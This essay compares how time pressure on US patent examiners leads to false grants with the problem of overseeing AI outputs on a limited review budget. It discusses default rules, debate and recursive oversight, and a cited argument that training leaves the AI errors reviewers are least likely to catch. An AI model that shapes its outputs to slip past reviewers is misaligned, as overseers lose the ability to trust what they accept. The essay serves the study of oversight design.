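# What time-limited patent examination shows about overseeing AI outputs

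## How patent examination works and why it resembles AI oversight

A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for up to 20 years from the application date. In the United States, inventors apply to the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), where an examiner reads the application, searches for similar earlier work and decides whether the invention meets the legal requirements. The examiner has about 20 hours to do this. The applicant knows the invention far better and can spend much more time and money arguing for it.

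People who check the work of capable AI systems face much the same problem as patent examiners. A model can produce a proof, a program or a research report faster than anyone can read it, and the work may draw on knowledge that the person who has to accept or reject it lacks. AI researchers have proposed several ways to handle this, and patent offices, which have dealt with a similar problem for a long time, have records of the results.

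The *overseer* is the patent examiner, human rater or AI judge who must accept or reject a claim or output. The *claimant* is the patent applicant or AI model whose work the overseer checks.

### From filing to search

Take an invented example. Someone has built an umbrella with a lamp in its handle, and files an application with this claim:

> 1. An umbrella comprising a canopy, a shaft, a handle, and a lamp in the handle that switches on when the canopy opens.

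A patent claim is a numbered sentence that defines what other people may not make, use or sell. Most of the rest of the application is the description, in which the applicant explains the invention and how to make and use it. Applicants must also be candid with the patent office, so they normally list the earlier patents and publications they know of that bear on the claim. Lawyers call such earlier public knowledge *prior art*.

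Contractors sort each application by technology, and the office routes it to an art unit, a group of eight to fifteen examiners who work in the same field. A supervisor then assigns it to an examiner. According to GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2025), an audit by the investigative arm of the US Congress, supervisors base this choice on each examiner's workload, not on the complexity of the application or the examiner's skills. The law professors Frakes and Wasserman interviewed former supervisors and, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, describe the choice within an art unit as generally random. This near-random assignment lets researchers compare the decisions of different examiners on roughly the same mix of applications. In GAO's focus groups, examiners complained of having to review technologies they did not know, and one pointed out that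 CRISPR and mRNA were not prevalent when they took their degree.

The examiner starts by working out what the claim covers. USPTO's *2103 Patent Examination Process*, a section of the manual that examiners follow, requires them to give a claim its broadest reasonable interpretation and not to narrow it with limits taken from the description. The umbrella claim does not mention rain, so it also covers a beach parasol with a self-lighting handle. The examiner then searches patents, published applications and technical literature. A thorough examiner also searches for features that appear only in the description, if the applicant might reasonably claim them later.

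### The four requirements

A patent claim has to pass four tests: eligible subject matter, clear disclosure, novelty and non-obviousness. Laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas are not eligible, and the same section of the statute requires an invention to be useful. Clear disclosure means that the description must enable a skilled person to make and use the invention without undue experimentation, and that the claims must define its boundaries with reasonable precision. An examiner can judge eligibility and disclosure largely from the application itself. Novelty and non-obviousness are harder to judge because they depend on what already exists outside the application.

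A claim lacks novelty if a single earlier document or product contains every element of it. Suppose a claim covers an umbrella with a lamp that switches on when the canopy opens, and the examiner finds an old patent on an umbrella with a lamp in the handle and a push button to turn it on. The lamp in the old patent does not switch on when the canopy opens, so the claim is still novel.

To assess obviousness, the examiner starts with the push-button umbrella and looks for the missing feature elsewhere, perhaps in a camping lantern that lights up when its frame unfolds. The examiner must also judge whether a person of ordinary skill in the field would have found it obvious to modify the umbrella in this way, and must write down the reasoning so that the applicant can challenge it.

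Obviousness takes longer to examine than novelty because an obviousness rejection can combine documents. If a search returns 40 documents worth reading, the examiner can check novelty against each one separately. But those documents form 780 pairs (40 × 39 ÷ 2) that might support an obviousness rejection, before counting groups of three. Examiners use judgment to narrow these down, but that requires understanding the field, and each remaining pair still needs an argument.

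Obviousness, which takes the longest to assess, is also the most common reason for rejection. Frakes and Wasserman collected records of 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 onward that had reached an outcome by July 2012. Examiners rejected at least one claim as obvious in 72 percent of applications and for lack of novelty in 56 percent. Disclosure problems came up in 35 percent, and eligibility or usefulness problems in 11 percent.

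### Who wins when the examiner finds nothing

An examiner can stop searching after finding a document that defeats the claim, but if time runs out first, the examiner cannot tell whether no such document exists or whether the search needed another hour. Any system of checking needs a *default rule* for what happens to a claim when the overseer finds no reason against it in the time allowed.

US patent law favors the applicant by default. Under USPTO's *706 Rejection of Claims*, an examiner should reject a claim if it is more likely than not unpatentable, and the office bears the burden of showing this. According to an opinion in *In Re Hans Oetiker*, a 1992 appeals-court case, the applicant is entitled to the patent if the evidence is evenly balanced. An examiner who cannot give reasons for rejection must therefore grant the patent. The paperwork also favors the applicant, because an examiner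 must write a reasoned argument to reject a claim but almost none to allow it.

The manual also instructs examiners not to allow an application until they have raised and resolved the issues that bear on patentability. But running out of time still favors the applicant. A hurried examiner can make a *false grant* (accepting a claim that deserved rejection) by doing nothing, while a *false rejection* (the refusal or abandonment of a claim that deserved acceptance) usually takes some work.

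### Office actions and the meaning of "final"

The examiner sends the applicant a written decision on the claims, called the first *office action*, with reasons for any rejection. Examiners are supposed to test every claim against every requirement at this stage, even if one defect is already enough to reject the claim, so that the applicant sees all the problems at once.

Most applicants get at least a partial rejection and reply by arguing against it or amending their claims. The umbrella's inventor might add a light sensor to the claim, so that the lamp switches on only when the canopy opens in the dark. The amended claim covers less, and the push-button umbrella and the lantern together no longer have every feature it describes. The examiner then has to search again for sensors, unless the first search already covered them.

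The second office action is normally final. The main exception is when the examiner raises a new objection that the applicant's changes did not cause. The office's work credits follow the same two steps. As GAO explains, an examiner earns 1.25 "counts" for the first action and at most 0.5 for a later one, so most of the credit is for examining the claims as the applicant first wrote them.

Despite its name, a final rejection does not necessarily end an application. An applicant who does nothing loses the application, but one who responds can appeal to the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, a tribunal inside the USPTO, or cancel the rejected claims and keep any that the examiner has allowed. The applicant can also get a fresh round of examination in one of two ways, which are easy to confuse.

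A *request for continued examination* (RCE) reopens the same application. The applicant pays a fee and submits something new, such as an amendment, argument or evidence, and the office no longer treats its rejection as final. The application keeps its number and stays with the same examiner. An applicant cannot use an RCE to switch to a separate invention. The umbrella's inventor, for example, could rewrite the lamp claim but could not replace it with a claim to an unrelated folding mechanism.

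A *continuation* is a new application that the applicant may file at any time before the earlier application is patented or abandoned, according to USPTO's *201 Types of Applications*. It may contain new claims, but its description may not add anything new. Under the statute quoted in USPTO's *211 Claiming the Benefit of an Earlier Filing Date*, the continuation gets the earlier application's filing date, so examiners judge the new claims against the prior art as of that date. The inventor could take a patent on the umbrella with the sensor now and keep arguing for the broader claim in a continuation. According to the treatise chapter *Chapter §11.07 Continuing Application Practice*, an applicant may file any number of continuations.

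In Frakes and Wasserman's data, an RCE counts as part of the original application, while a continuation counts as a rejection or abandonment of the old application followed by a new filing. Their grant rate of 68 percent therefore understates the share of inventions that end up with a patent.

### The scale of the work

At the end of fiscal year 2024, the USPTO employed 8,944 examiners. During that year it received about 527,000 new applications, or roughly 59 per examiner, and granted about 365,000 patents, some of them on applications from earlier years.

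The average of 20 hours per application has to cover reading, searching, comparing, writing the office actions, answering the applicant's arguments and often an interview with the applicant's attorney. GAO reports that the search can take about half of that time, and elsewhere puts search at approximately 40 percent of examiners' time. USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) gives a range from about 19 hours for the simplest technologies to about 35 for the most complex. The office then adjusts the hours for seniority, with grade 12 as the standard. A grade 14 examiner with full authority to sign decisions must produce 1.35 times as much, which reduces 19 hours to 14 and 35 to 26. A beginner at grade 5 has a factor of 0.55 and would get about 64 hours for the most complex case. The office sets these hours by technology and grade, with small additions for such things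 as long claims, and does not adjust them for how hard a particular claim will be to refute.

### Oversight of AI systems

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to keep supervising AI models reliably after they reach broadly human-level performance. Supervision here means labels, critiques or the reward signals that steer a model's training. More simply, it is a family of methods for judging AI outputs that the overseer could not reliably judge unaided. Three of these methods recur in the literature.

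In *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a weaker judge chooses an answer. Training rewards each system for winning, so each has an incentive to expose flaws in the other's case.

In *recursive oversight*, people use AI systems they have already overseen to help them oversee stronger ones. In one version, a person supervises a model with the help of an assistant model that points out problems, and supervises the assistant in the same way.

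In *AI-assisted review*, a person judges a piece of work using AI critiques, searches or summaries. The person makes the decision, and the AI assistant may be unreliable.

One of the experiments by Bowman and colleagues closely resembles a patent examiner's work. Participants had 5 minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. They could question an AI assistant that had access to the story but often made mistakes. On this task and on a set of specialized exam questions, people with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36 points. The experiment was small, with five people per task and 100 questions each, and the researchers dropped one participant from each group for doing too well without help. The assistant also wasn't trying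 to get wrong answers accepted, whereas patent applicants and AI debaters assigned the wrong side have a stake in the outcome.

That experiment's time limit was artificial, but AI oversight faces real ones. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* attributes part of the difficulty to throughput and delay, because a fixed budget yields too few judgments and they arrive too late. Patent offices face both problems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that when AI agents do research, training removes the mistakes that reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to notice. The paper supports this with an argument rather than a measurement. A clear parallel is the patent attorney who drafts claims for a living and knows what examiners tend to miss.

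The correspondences look like this:

| Role | Patent examination | AI oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Examiner | Human rater or AI judge |
| Claimant | Applicant | AI model |
| Object of the check | Patent claim | Answer, proof, program or plan |
| Evidence | Prior art | Facts, documents and tests within the judge's reach |
| Limit on effort | About 20 hours per application | Budget of reviewer time or computation |
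| Acceptance | Grant | Acceptance of the output, or reward in training |
| Another attempt | RCE or continuation | Revised or newly generated output |

No published work appears to draw this comparison at length. The table is a hypothesis to test against the patent evidence, and some rows may well fail. For instance, training can change a model's behavior after every verdict, which has no close match among applicants. The table omits the default rule because patent law fixes it in the applicant's favor, whereas the designers of an AI oversight system can choose whether to allow or block an output that nobody has managed to fault.

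## How less review time changes decisions

Time is the easiest part of the comparison to test, because the patent office cuts examiners' hours per application when it promotes them. In their 2017 study, Frakes and Wasserman used these cuts to study about 9,000 examiners between 2002 and 2012, comparing each one's decisions before and after promotion across nearly 1.2 million applications.

The regression compares examiners with themselves over their careers because people who reach the senior grades may always have been more lenient than those who left early. In a simple comparison of senior and junior examiners, that difference would look like an effect of review time. Giving each examiner a separate baseline removes the influence of any trait that stays the same over a career. The regression also includes a baseline for each calendar year to account for changes that affected the whole office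 at once.

Each promotion on the General Schedule (GS), the federal pay scale, cuts an examiner's hours per application by roughly 10 to 15 percent. The table shows the hours for artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, and for compound tools, one of the least complex. The last two columns show the rise in the grant rate relative to GS-7, in percentage points.

| Grade | Hours, compound tools | Hours, AI | Rise in grant rate | Rise with years of experience controlled |
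|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 19.7 | 45.1 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 17.3 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 15.3 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 13.8 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 12.0 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, partial signing authority | 11.0 | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 10.2 | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

A GS-14 examiner gets about half the hours per application that a GS-7 examiner gets, and has a grant rate 18.6 percentage points higher. The 10.3-point difference in the last column is safer to quote because it excludes the effect of experience, which raises examiners' grant rates by 7 or 8 points in their first few years whatever their grade. Frakes and Wasserman found almost the same difference, 10.4 points, in a much smaller group of examiners who started at GS-7 and reached at least GS-14 within the period. When they analyzed 37 technologies separately, grant rates rose with promotion in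 all of them, apart from early dips in a few fields such as drugs, where most examiners start at a higher grade.

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that if every examiner had as much time as a GS-7 examiner, the office's overall grant rate would fall by about 14 percentage points, or 40,000 to 45,000 patents a year. That estimate uses the larger set of effects. The same calculation, controlling for experience, gives a drop of about 7 points, or some 21,000 patents a year.

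The hours in the table are quotas, not measurements of the time examiners spend. An examiner can spend 30 hours on a difficult application by hurrying through others, as long as total output stays high enough. In all six focus groups that GAO held for its 2025 audit, examiners also said they worked unpaid hours or worked through paid leave to meet their targets. Actual time may therefore fall by less than the quotas do, in which case each lost hour does more damage than the table implies.

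### What examiners cut

Examiners with less time appear to search less. On average, examiners contribute 55 percent of the prior art citations listed on a US patent, and applicants contribute the rest. The examiner share is 5.1 points lower at GS-14 than at GS-7, where examiners get more time, or 2.0 points lower after controlling for experience. Frakes and Wasserman admit that this share is a crude measure of effort, partly because it covers only granted patents.

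The evidence on obviousness is stronger. Obviousness makes up about 45 percent of the grounds on which examiners reject applications. That share falls by 5 percentage points by GS-14, and nearly all of the drop remains after controlling for experience. Rejections on other grounds level off with promotion but do not fall. Examiners seem to cut back first on obviousness, which takes the longest to assess.

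To assess the quality of the extra patents, Frakes and Wasserman looked at 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese offices, which apply broadly similar standards and spend more on each application. Overall, 44 percent of the US patents also won approval at both offices. That share was 7 percentage points lower for patents granted by GS-14 examiners than for those granted by GS-7 examiners.

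The 7-point drop in the average reflects a much larger gap between the extra patents, which a GS-7 examiner would not have granted, and the rest. A GS-7 examiner would have granted most of the same patents, so the extra ones have to account for the whole drop. By the arithmetic above, the grant rate at GS-14 is about 71 percent, controlling for experience. If 10.3 points of that come from promotion, about one patent in seven is extra, and the extra patents would have to succeed abroad roughly 48 points less often than the others to lower the average by 7 points. On the larger estimate of 18.6 points, about one patent in four is extra and the gap is 27 points.

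This rough calculation assumes that promotion leaves the other patents as good as before, and that inventions with foreign applications resemble the rest. The 7-point estimate also has a standard error of 2.1, and a refusal by the European or Japanese patent office does not prove a US patent invalid. Still, the extra patents look a good deal weaker than ordinary ones.

### Why the errors run in one direction

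Under the US default rule, a hurried examiner errs mostly by accepting applications that should be rejected.

Frakes and Wasserman thought it unlikely that hurried examiners would write vague rejections instead of allowing applications, because even a bad rejection takes longer to write than an allowance. The applicant then responds to the weak rejection, so the examiner has to spend more time on the same case. A weak rejection may also prompt an appeal or draw attention when a supervisor evaluates the examiner's work.

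A simple model with invented numbers gives a sense of how quickly false grants can build up. Suppose every bad claim has one flaw, and an examiner who is looking for it has the same chance of finding it in each hour. If the rate is *r* per hour, the probability that a bad claim survives *t* hours is

exp(−*rt*)

With *r* = 0.115, a 20-hour search misses 10 percent of bad claims, and a 10-hour search misses exp(−1.15), or 32 percent. In general, halving the time changes a miss rate *m* to its square root, and doubling the time changes it to *m*², so a 40-hour search would miss 1 percent.

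Suppose an overseer reviews 100 claims, 40 of them bad, under one of two default rules. Under the first, the overseer accepts a claim unless they find a flaw. Under the second, the overseer rejects a claim unless they find proof that it is good, which they do for good claims at the same rate *r*.

| Default | Error | 20 hours | 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | Bad claims accepted | 4 | 13 |
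| Accept | Good claims refused | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | Bad claims accepted | 0 | 0 |
| Refuse | Good claims refused | 6 | 19 |

The zeros depend on the simplifying assumption that nobody mistakes a good claim for a flawed one or accepts a false proof. Under that assumption, who is harmed by the shorter review time depends only on the default. Accepting by default harms the public, which has to live with bad patents, while refusing by default harms the people with good claims.

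Refusal by default only works if an overseer can establish that a claim is good. Patent examiners find this nearly impossible for novelty, because no search can cover every document. Some AI outputs are easier to verify, since a program can be run through a thorough set of tests and software can check every step of a formal proof. Strategic plans and literature reviews usually can't be verified this way, so a strict default of refusal would block nearly all of them.

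The model is too simple in at least three ways, and each changes the effect of losing an hour. First, examiners spend only 40 to 50 percent of their time searching, according to GAO. If an examiner with 20 hours searches for 8 and needs the other 12 to read the application and write the decisions, a cut of 4 hours halves the search time. A 20 percent cut in total time then has the effect that the model gives for a 50 percent cut.

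Less time also affects obviousness rejections more than novelty rejections. A novelty rejection needs only one document, but suppose an obviousness rejection needs two and the examiner has to find both. If the chance of missing each one is 10 percent, the chance of missing at least one is 19 percent. With half the time, the chance of missing each one rises to 32 percent, and the chance of missing at least one rises to 53 percent. This fits the finding that obviousness rejections fall the most.

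The third simplification, that all flaws are equally hard to find, has the opposite effect. Suppose examiners find 80 percent of flaws at a rate of 0.5 per hour and the other 20 percent at only 0.035 per hour. They still miss about 10 percent of bad claims after 20 hours of search. But they miss 15 percent after 10 hours, instead of the 32 percent expected with a single rate, and 5 percent after 40 hours, instead of 1 percent. They find nearly all the easy flaws early and spend the remaining time looking for hard ones. Patent office officials told GAO that extra examination time brings diminishing returns, as we would expect if flaws vary in this way. They also said that applicants seemed satisfied with the quality of examination, but applicants benefit from false grants.

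### Is it the time or the promotion?

The office gives senior examiners fewer hours because it expects them to work faster. In the model, an examiner who finds flaws twice as fast needs half the time to get the same miss rate. The rise in grant rates at promotion suggests that examiners do not speed up enough to make up for the lost hours, at least not immediately.

The trend between promotions supports this. Frakes and Wasserman tracked grant rates year by year within each senior grade and found that the rate jumps when an examiner is promoted, then eventually drifts down while the examiner stays in that grade. From the ninth year at GS-14, it is more than 5 percentage points below where it started. Obviousness rejections follow the reverse pattern, dropping at promotion and then recovering. Examiners seem to learn how to build good rejections in the hours they have, until the next promotion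 reduces those hours.

Promotion changes other things too, most importantly signing authority. Up to GS-13, another examiner with full authority has to approve the work. A GS-13 with partial authority can sign first office actions alone, and a GS-14 can sign everything. Examiners may become more lenient when their work gets less scrutiny, but that can't explain the whole pattern, because 6.6 of the 10.3 points come before an examiner gains any signing authority.

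Frakes and Wasserman concede that supervisors might relax informally before then. They doubt that this explains the results, because the sawtooth would appear only if supervisors eased off at each promotion and then gradually tightened up again. It is also unclear why an examiner who was slacking would cut back mainly on obviousness.

Higher pay is a weaker explanation. Examiners also get raises within a grade, without losing review time, and their grant rates do not climb steadily with those raises. The office also does not seem to promote examiners just as they become more lenient, because those who rise fastest start with lower grant rates. The applications do not seem to change either. Frakes and Wasserman checked two features that examiners cannot influence, whether the applicant was a large organization and whether the applicant had filed first in Europe or Japan. Neither changed much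 with promotion.

The economists Matcham and Schankerman, who have estimated a statistical model of examination, object that the study cannot separate the effect of time from the effects of incentives and motivation. The criticism is fair because an examiner's reasons for working hard may change with grade, even though bonuses and work credits follow the same basic rules at every grade. A GS-14 has already won the promotion that a GS-13 is working toward. The estimates for the lowest grades are also weak because only 16 percent of examiners stay at GS-7 for more than a year, so separating the effect of time from that of experience there relies heavily on examiners who were promoted slowly.

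The direction of the effect therefore seems well established, and lost time is the best single explanation for it. The size is much less certain. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that doubling all examiners' hours would lower the grant rate by 9 to 24 percentage points.

### Suspecting a flaw and proving it

An examiner may strongly suspect that a claim is obvious but have to grant the patent anyway because they never find documents to support that suspicion. The search model doesn't cover this case, because in it false grants happen only when the examiner fails to notice the problem.

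Lei and Wright (2017), in *Why weak patents?*, tested whether examiners can tell weak applications from strong ones. They used the outcome of the related European application to judge whether a US patent was weak. To measure effort, they used software that compares the wording of patents to estimate how much earlier work an examiner could have cited. US examiners searched harder on the weaker patents, which suggests they had some idea which ones were doubtful and granted them anyway.

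The subtitle of Lei and Wright's 2009 draft named two rival explanations, "Rational Ignorance or Pro-'customer' Tilt?" Rational ignorance is the idea that examining every application thoroughly would be wasteful, since most patents never matter to anyone. On that view, examiners don't know which patents are weak because finding out takes too much work. The 2017 result counts against this explanation, at least in its pure form. It fits better with a tilt toward the applicant, and one obvious source of that is the burden of proof.

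The evidence is indirect because European examiners can disagree with American ones for reasons unrelated to quality, and similar wording is only a proxy for relevant prior art. The finding also does not contradict Frakes and Wasserman. An examiner who suspects a flaw in the second hour may need fifteen more hours to prove it, so cutting hours would still produce false grants.

If examiners have useful suspicions that they cannot prove, the patent office could direct extra hours or a second reader to the cases they doubt. If they noticed nothing, the only remedy would be more time or better searching for all cases. AI developers could also target extra review by asking reviewers for a confidence score, since a decision to accept or reject an output doesn't record their doubts. The doubtful outputs could then get a longer look.

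### Examiners' hours since 2019

Most of the time allotments in Frakes and Wasserman's study date from 1976. The patent office added two hours for every application in 2010 and revised the allotments again in 2019, giving examiners about 9 percent more time on average. The amount of time depended on factors such as the application's length and number of claims. According to figures the office gave GAO, the number of office actions that failed to comply with the law then fell 27 percent, from 2,708 in fiscal 2020 to 1,984 in fiscal 2023.

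The reported drop is plausible because it lies between two estimates from the simple model. With 9 percent more search time, a 10 percent miss rate would fall by about a fifth, to about 8 percent. If an examiner's total time rose 9 percent from 20 hours and all the extra time went into an 8-hour search, the miss rate would fall to 6 percent.

These error counts are poor evidence of what the extra time did. A count can fall because reviewers checked fewer decisions. The total of non-compliant actions also includes unjustified rejections, so it does not isolate false grants. Every examiner worked under the new schedule, so there was no comparison group. In fiscal 2021 the office also changed how it appraises examiners' performance, and it was adding AI search features during these years. GAO concluded that the office had never rigorously evaluated the effect of the extra time, partly because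 it had set no quality goal for the added time. In most of the focus groups, examiners said they often did not complete a thorough search. One examiner said that asking for more hours was "a cardinal sin" in their art unit.

In fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025, the USPTO tightened its demands again by raising the output an examiner needs for a "fully successful" rating from 95 to 100 percent of the target. An examiner allotted 20 hours per application could previously take about 21 and still get that rating, but now must keep to 20. The required output for GS-15 examiners rose by about 7 percent. Examiners now get one extra hour for interviews per new application or request for continued examination, and need a supervisor's approval to get time for another interview.

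Some of the changes favored quality. The weight of output in an examiner's rating rose from 30 to 40 percent, and so did the weight of quality, while meeting deadlines counted for less. The office also doubled the minimum number of in-depth quality reviews per examiner. Examiners still have to meet both the output target and the quality standard in the same hours.

The U.S. Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) is trying to reduce its backlog. According to GAO's *U.S. Patent and Trademark Office*, published on November 5, 2026, about 838,000 applications were waiting for a first decision in January 2025. To get that number below 599,000, the office has required examiners to handle more applications, cut their training and expanded the use of AI search tools. By August 2026 the backlog was down to about 756,000, but the average wait for a final decision had grown by 11 percent. In April 2026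 the office announced that, for the first time in nearly a decade, examiners were issuing more first office actions in a fiscal year than it was receiving new applications (USPTO, 2026). It said the effort behind this was also improving quality.

GAO is less confident, finding that the office is unlikely to reach its target before 2031 unless examiner attrition falls, even with examiners doing more work. Attrition rose from 2.9 percent in fiscal 2020 to 7.6 percent in fiscal 2025 and was still 7.6 percent in the year to August 2026. The examiners' union, former officials and others warned that the heavier workload could cause more examiners to leave and lower the quality of examination. These forecasts fit the promotion evidence, but nobody has yet measured how the 2026 rules affected false grants.

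When a senior examiner (GS-14) leaves and a junior one (GS-7) takes over, the hours for each application roughly double, which slows the office but may make examination stricter. Frakes and Wasserman present their results as challenging the common belief that keeping examiners longer is vital for patent quality. But the sawtooth pattern in their grant rates suggests that examiners become stricter with practice when their hours stay fixed. A beginner has more time but finds flaws more slowly, and shorter training is unlikely to help.

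### Oversight as a question of quantity

*Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* raises a throughput problem that affects even outputs people could judge reasonably well with enough time. Discussions of AI oversight often focus on outputs that no human could judge with any amount of time.

In the search model, *r* represents ability and *t* represents time. If a reviewer lacks the ability to find a flaw, *r* is zero and more time doesn't help. Otherwise, finding 90 percent of flaws takes 2.3/*r* hours. An output ten times harder to check than the 20-hour patent claim would take 200 hours. A reviewer could spend that long on one important output, but doing so for a million is impractical, so a lack of ability and a lack of time can look much the same in practice.

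The US Patent and Trademark Office reports that examiners spent about 77 percent of their paid time examining in fiscal 2025, or roughly 1,600 hours each. At 20 hours per case, its nearly 9,000 examiners could therefore handle about 700,000 cases a year, which is fewer than the number of outputs an AI system with millions of users produces in a day.

An assistant that helps the reviewer find flaws raises *r*, and in the model doubling *r* has the same effect as doubling the time. The reading experiment by Bowman and colleagues can be understood this way, because people with five minutes did much better when they could question an AI about the story. But everyone had five minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether an assistant or an extra ten minutes would have helped more.

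An overseer with a fixed budget also has to choose between checking a few outputs thoroughly and checking many quickly. Frakes and Wasserman describe the patent office's version of this choice as a constraint. The hours spent per application, multiplied by the cost of an hour and the number of applications, cannot exceed the budget, so spending more time on each application means deciding fewer of them.

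Suppose the reviewer has 1,000 hours to review 100 outputs, 40 of them bad, and finds flaws at the same rate as before.

| Plan | Bad outputs caught | Bad outputs missed in review | Bad outputs never reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check 50 for 20 hours each | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Check all 100 for 10 hours each | 27 | 13 | 0 |

Which plan is better depends on what happens to unreviewed outputs. At the patent office, unreviewed claims wait, so the thorough plan lets through 2 bad claims and the quick one 13. However, the thorough plan causes delays, including for people with good inventions. If unreviewed outputs go straight into use, as they do when a developer audits only a sample, the thorough plan lets through 22 bad outputs and the quick plan is better.

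Frakes and Wasserman point out that anyone can count a backlog, while a wrongly granted patent may take years to discover. This could tempt the patent office to give examiners too little time for each application. An AI company faces the same temptation to cut review time, because users notice a slow response immediately but may never notice a flaw that the review missed.

Unlike the patent office, AI developers can run the experiment directly. They can plant known flaws in a set of outputs and randomly give reviewers ten, twenty or forty minutes. If they also vary whether an undecided case counts as accepted or refused, they can measure the effect of time under each default without promotions confounding the results.

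## Error rates in patent examination and what drives them

Hurried examiners grant more patents, but the grant rate doesn't show how many were granted wrongly. To count errors, researchers need to know which claims deserved to pass, and no patent office records this. *Screening Property Rights for Innovation* (Matcham and Schankerman, 2023) estimates it from the wording of about 20 million US patent claims. The paper combines these estimates with 55 million examiner decisions from 2010 to 2015 to estimate how often examiners err, then simulates how the errors would change under different rules.

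Their October 2023 draft sets out the whole model. *Econometrica* published the final version in 2026, and the known headline figures changed only slightly. The estimated share of claims that start out too close to earlier work was 83 percent in the draft and 81 percent in *How well does patent screening work?*, a podcast about the January 2026 version (Phillips and Schankerman 2026). The estimated annual social cost of examination fell from $25.5 billion in the draft to $24.7 billion in a later abstract of *Screening Property Rights for Innovation*.

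### Scoring claims by their wording

The software turns the text of each claim into a list of numbers, so that claims with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two claims is the angle between their lists, on a scale from 0 to 1. A claim's score is its distance from the nearest claim in any earlier US patent, going back to 1976. Matcham and Schankerman score only independent claims, which stand on their own instead of adding detail to another claim, and the median application has three of these.

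The scores track examiners' decisions. Matcham and Schankerman sorted claims into twenty bands by distance and found that examiners were less likely to reject the more distant ones for lack of novelty or for obviousness. Patents with more distant claims also took fewer rounds to grant.

However, the scores miss some of what an examiner has to look for. They compare a claim only with earlier patent claims, so a journal article or a product on sale doesn't count. They also measure the distance to one earlier claim at a time. The umbrella with a self-lighting handle could be fairly far from both the push-button umbrella and the camping lantern and still be an obvious combination of the two. The count of false grants therefore probably leaves out many obvious patents, the kind hurried examiners seem most likely to let through.

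Matcham and Schankerman need a threshold to judge whether a claim is too close. They treat the distance of the closest claim each examiner ever granted as that examiner's personal minimum. Some examiners knowingly grant claims that are too close, so their minimums are too low. Matcham and Schankerman assume that the most scrupulous examiner in each of the office's technology centers never does this, and use the highest personal minimum in each center as its legal threshold. These thresholds range from 0.48 to 0.52.

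In this model, a claim is valid if it would satisfy the strictest examiner in the field. If that examiner requires more than the law does, some of the patents classified as invalid are legally valid. To reduce the effect of any single stray decision, Matcham and Schankerman replaced each examiner's minimum with the first or fifth percentile of the distances that examiner granted, and got similar estimates.

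### How a bad claim gets through

The model treats examination as a game between an applicant and an examiner. The applicant knows the claim's true distance from earlier work, *D*, and chooses a level of *padding*, *p*, which means claiming more than the invention justifies. An honest claim has *p* = 1, and a claim that is 8 percent too broad has *p* = 1.08. Padding makes the claim more valuable but brings it closer to earlier patents:

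value = *p* × honest value

distance = *D* / *p*

The examiner never sees *D* or *p*, only the distance of the claim as written, multiplied by an error *e*:

assessed distance = (*D* / *p*) × *e*

Suppose an honest version of the umbrella claim has a distance of 0.40, the threshold is 0.50, and the inventor pads the claim by 8 percent. The written claim then has a distance of 0.40 / 1.08, or 0.37. An examiner who overestimates distances by 2 percent estimates it at 0.38 and rejects the claim.

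In the model, an applicant who continues after a rejection cuts the padding of each rejected claim by a quarter. This lowers *p* from 1.08 to 0.81 and raises the true distance to 0.494, just short of the threshold. The examiner sees 0.504 and grants the patent, which is a false grant.

In the 2023 draft, the average application has 8 percent padding, and one in ten has at least 31 percent. Applicants pad valuable inventions more, so the average rises to 10 percent when weighted by value.

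Padding is a smaller part of the problem than it appears from these numbers. The draft's figure of 83 percent below the threshold is for claims before any padding. The average unpadded claim has a distance of only 0.37, so most inventors would have to narrow their claims even if nobody padded. On the draft's estimated distribution, padding every claim by 8 percent would raise the share below the threshold from 83 to about 89 percent.

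An examiner can also grant a claim while knowing that it is too close to prior art. Work credits shrink as an applicant files repeated requests for continued examination, so an early grant can be tempting. In the model, this temptation is weighed against *intrinsic motivation*, the discomfort examiners feel about granting claims they believe are invalid. Matcham and Schankerman measure this discomfort in credits. For a typical grade 12 examiner in one technology center, granting a patent in which every claim is invalid feels like losing 2.25 credits, more than the 2 credits earned for a first-round grant. If only one claim in three is invalid, the discomfort falls to 0.75 credits.

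### How many decisions are wrong

Matcham and Schankerman chose the model's parameters so that simulated applications would match 40 statistics from real ones, such as the share granted in each round. The table below shows the resulting error rates from the 2023 draft. The last column weights each claim by its distance from the threshold. If the threshold is 0.50, for example, a claim at 0.40 counts ten times as much as one at 0.49.

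| Error | Applications with at least one | Share of claims | Share of claims, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid claims in granted patents | 19% | 7% | 2% |
| Valid claims in abandoned applications | 36% | 18% | 6% |

Examination clearly removes many bad claims if 83 percent start below the threshold and only 7 percent of granted claims are still below it. But a patent contains several claims, and each one adds to the chance that at least one is invalid. For three claims that each have an independent 7 percent chance of being invalid, that chance is 1 − 0.93³, or about 20 percent, which is almost the figure in the table.

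Most of the errors are close calls. The weighting can reduce 7 percent to 2 percent only if the invalid claims in granted patents are, on average, about a quarter as far from the threshold as the valid ones.

This is only partly reassuring. In the model, examiners' estimates vary by only about 2 percent around their average, which barely allows for an examiner missing the one document that would make the claim unpatentable. If that document is a conference paper, the distance score doesn't account for it either. Some real errors may be much larger than those the model can detect.

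Matcham and Schankerman point out that the 36 percent is not strictly a rate of examiner error, since an examiner is right to refuse a patent while any of its claims is invalid. Some applicants also abandon valid claims because they no longer want them. The draft estimates a 14 percent chance in each round that the invention becomes worthless, for example because its owner finds it would cost too much to bring to market.

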